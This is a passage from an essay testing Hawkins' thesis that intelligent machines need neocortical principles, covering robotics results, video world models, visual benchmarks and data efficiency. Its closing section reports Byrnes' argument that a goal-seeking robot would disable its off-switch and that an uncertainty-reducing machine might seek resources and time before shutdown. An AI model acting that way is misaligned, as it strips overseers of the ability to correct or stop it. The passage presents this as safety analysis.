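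Results with other robots support the same conclusion. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with impressive results after five tries. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places in the company's index of robot skill, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground sells evaluations of such systems and acknowledges that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

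These models can direct movement without learning the way Hawkins says a brain must. Their failures with laundry suggest that they learn less from text and pictures about soft objects, which change shape when pulled. Monty is not yet a better solution, because it has never used its models to move or alter anything.

### World models that learn from video

Other researchers agree with Hawkins that text is not enough and train networks on video instead. They often call the result a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the term is applied to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and says that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

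Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues described in 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicted abstract features instead of every pixel, so it could ignore details like the exact movement of leaves. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements, to predict how each movement would change the scene. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, carries out the first step of the most promising one, and repeats the process with a new view of the scene. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories where it had never trained.

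This is a forward model in the strict sense, but it learned by passing errors back through the whole network and has no cortical columns. Its training still partly supports Hawkins, because the million hours of watching didn't teach it to control the arm, and it had to learn that from recordings of an arm in motion. But people controlled the arms in those recordings, so the system didn't have to explore for itself.

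V-JEPA 2 also has a weakness that Hawkins could have predicted. It receives no coordinate system linking the camera to the arm, so it has to infer from the image which way "left" is. Moving the camera could cause errors, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

### Reference frames and visual mistakes

If deep networks lack reference frames, they should have trouble judging where things are and which way they face. Much of the evidence fits this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. At least one model had failed each question in an early trial. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.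 Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

More reasoning helped little with visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, the share of visual groups it passed rose only from 67% to 70%, while the share of mathematical and algorithmic groups rose from 55% to 98%. People showed the opposite pattern to the models, doing best on the visual questions and worse on the mathematical ones.

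Models have the same difficulty on other tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, including mistakes about size, geometry and facing direction, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before a newer model was added, all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in all three runs. Failures shared by such different models suggest a common limitation.

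This is the best support that current AI gives Hawkins, but it doesn't show that the models lack reference frames. A model that couldn't represent position should fail all four variants of a question about position. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, and that most of the groups the better models failed contained a single troublesome question. Unreliable perception explains this better than a missing ability does, and it could result from too little visual training or a coarse view of the image. None of these benchmarks compared networks that have explicit reference frames with networks that don't.

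The exam also doesn't show that people see better than the models overall. Human volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they received, compared with 97.8% for the best model, though the volunteers didn't see every variant. No people took the repeated test. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

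Some deep networks form something like a reference frame. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found the positions of the pieces in its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its own speed and turns, and some of its units fired in a grid pattern, as a rat's grid cells do. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such grids appear only with particular design choices. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim about deep networks. Researchers don't yet know whether the largest models have a frame they can use for any object.

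### Learning continually and from little

The charge of rigidity is still largely fair. A language model usually keeps the same connection weights after its release, so its work for one user doesn't change what it knows. It can learn within a conversation, and it can write notes for later, as the models with the humanoid did. Notes work well for facts and procedures but are probably a poor way to store a feel for how cloth folds.

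But lasting learning may not be necessary for intelligence at a given moment. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. However, he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation. His case also counts against treating continual learning as a neocortical principle, because his new memories didn't last even though most of his neocortex was intact.

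Calling such models "greedy" is also fair. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. The model received roughly 100,000 times as much language. The child also learns from sight and touch, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the exaggeration would have to be enormous to account for all of it. By Chollet's measure, which gives higher scores for learning from less experience, such a model is much less intelligent than its results suggest.

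### More than one way to be intelligent

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if things with different internal workings can share it. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that a person and an octopus could both feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. If general intelligence is also multiply realisable, the neocortex is one way to achieve it and engineers can look for others.

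Hawkins accepts part of this, since he thinks silicon could do what neurons do. The disagreement is about how much else can vary. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. For example, two people can add the same numbers by writing them in columns or by sliding beads on an abacus. Hawkins thinks an intelligent machine could have different parts from the neocortex but must follow the same procedure. The theorem about world models constrains only what the system computes.

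An example can prove that a procedure works without ruling out alternatives, so Hole and Ahmad's appeal to the brain as the only known example of intelligence doesn't show that machines need neocortical principles. It also leaves open which features of the brain matter, because the human neocortex never works without a thalamus, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Similar circuits in unrelated lineages would be better evidence of necessity. Birds provide some, since their sensory areas seem to have evolved column-like circuits partly independently of mammals, but the crow's planning area has no known columns.

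A supporter of Hawkins can question how different the alternatives are. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, because the difference in metal doesn't affect how they work. If a language model turned out to store objects in learned coordinates and to reason by moving between them, Hawkins could reasonably say that it followed his principles. But the model would have acquired those principles in training, without engineers copying them from a brain. His claim would have changed from advice about how to build intelligent machines into a prediction about what researchers will find inside them. Researchers could test that prediction as Li and colleagues tested the Othello network, by locating the coordinates, disrupting them and checking whether the model loses its ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

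### Efficiency

A more modest claim, that machines may not need cortical principles but would learn from less data and use less energy with them, is easier to defend. Hole and Ahmad hint at this when they suggest that, because deep networks need so many examples, studying the brain could lead to more efficient learning. Monty learns household objects quickly, which is encouraging, though ordinary geometry may explain it. An illustration caption in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo in The Transmitter, also suggests that neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term.

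The modest claim is consistent with every success of deep learning described so far, because a wasteful method can still work. It matters most where data or power is limited, as in a robot that has to learn its way around a particular kitchen. The claim would fail if other methods became as efficient first, and engineers who have never studied the neocortex are also trying to make training less wasteful.

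### Would a machine neocortex want anything?

Hawkins holds that the neocortex is only a map and that the old brain supplies the drives. A machine that copied only the neocortex, he argues, would understand the world without fear, ambition or an urge to survive, unless engineers deliberately added them. In *A Thousand Brains* he therefore rejects the idea that intelligent machines inherently threaten humanity's existence, though he accepts that people could misuse them.

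Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Hawkins inspired to study the brain, explains in *Book review* that Hawkins places most of the brain's complexity in the old brain and thinks engineers can ignore it. Byrnes objects that a useful machine must have goals, so its designers will have to supply some replacement for the old brain's drives, and nobody knows how to do so reliably. The machine forms its own concepts as it learns, so a designer who wants it to care about human welfare has to attach that goal to the right concept in the model it has learned.

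He also objects that a machine doesn't need an instinct for survival to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee might succeed 95% of the time if left alone. A 20% chance of someone switching it off on the way would lower its chance of success to 76%, so it will disable the switch if it can. A robot with a better map is more likely to notice that option.

Richens and colleagues show that little is needed to turn a world model into an agent. They describe an environment, a goal and a policy, any two of which largely determine the third. Someone with an accurate world model can therefore add a goal and calculate what to do, without further training. Hawkins is right that the model alone has no goals, but this is little protection because anyone can supply one.

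Even a learner with no practical task needs something to decide where to move its sensor, such as Monty's hypothesis-testing policy. That policy is harmless in a program that inspects mugs, but a drive to reduce uncertainty could give a far more capable machine a reason to seek more sensors, more computing power and more time before anyone turns it off.
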